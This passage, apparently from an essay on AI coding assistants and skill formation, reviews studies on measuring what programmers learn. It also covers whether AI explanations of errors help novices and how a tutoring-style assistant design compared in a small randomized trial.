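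*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Usage logs cover millions of conversations but don't record what anyone learned. A long trial would have to keep some programmers away from AI for months, and many of METR's developers refused to give it up for even half of their tasks.

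Testing people later without AI is more practical. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) did this by adding questions to a supervised paper exam that students took about six weeks after a short lesson on using AI to learn. Surveys can't replace such tests. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named loss of skill as a risk, but the study notes that this doesn't establish any measurable change in ability.

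### Assistants that explain errors and teach checking

The opposing argument is that an assistant can give people more practice with errors, or help them understand errors they couldn't have resolved alone. A beginner who can't interpret an error message learns little from it, but an explanation may let them diagnose the fault and recognise it next time.

Less experienced programmers seem to value AI explanations of faults more. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), programmers with one year of experience rated AI explanations of faults in beginners' programs higher than programmers with three years did. The study concludes that the explanations have substantial educational value for novices. But novices may have given higher ratings because they were less able to see what was wrong or missing in the explanations. The ratings also don't measure whether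 anyone learned to find a fault.

How a programmer asks for help could make a difference. Someone with the faulty bill function could ask the assistant to fix it. They could instead ask for a few totals that might expose a fault, then work out the correct shares by hand. The second request leaves the programmer to notice the lost cent and explain it. Pădurean and colleagues similarly propose requiring students to explain why the code failed a test before sending another prompt.

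*AI Cosmos* (2026) provides some experimental support for designing assistants this way. The researchers randomly assigned students to an ordinary chat assistant, an assistant acting as a teacher, or a system that used the same model but set up exercises in which students wrote, ran and debugged code. A week later, the students faced two new problems that varied what they had practised, and those who had used the exercise system showed the largest gains. Only 54 of the 140 students recruited completed the study, leaving fewer than 20 in each group, and the most motivated may have been the most likely to stay. Every group also used AI, so the study does not show whether any of these assistants is better than practising without AI.
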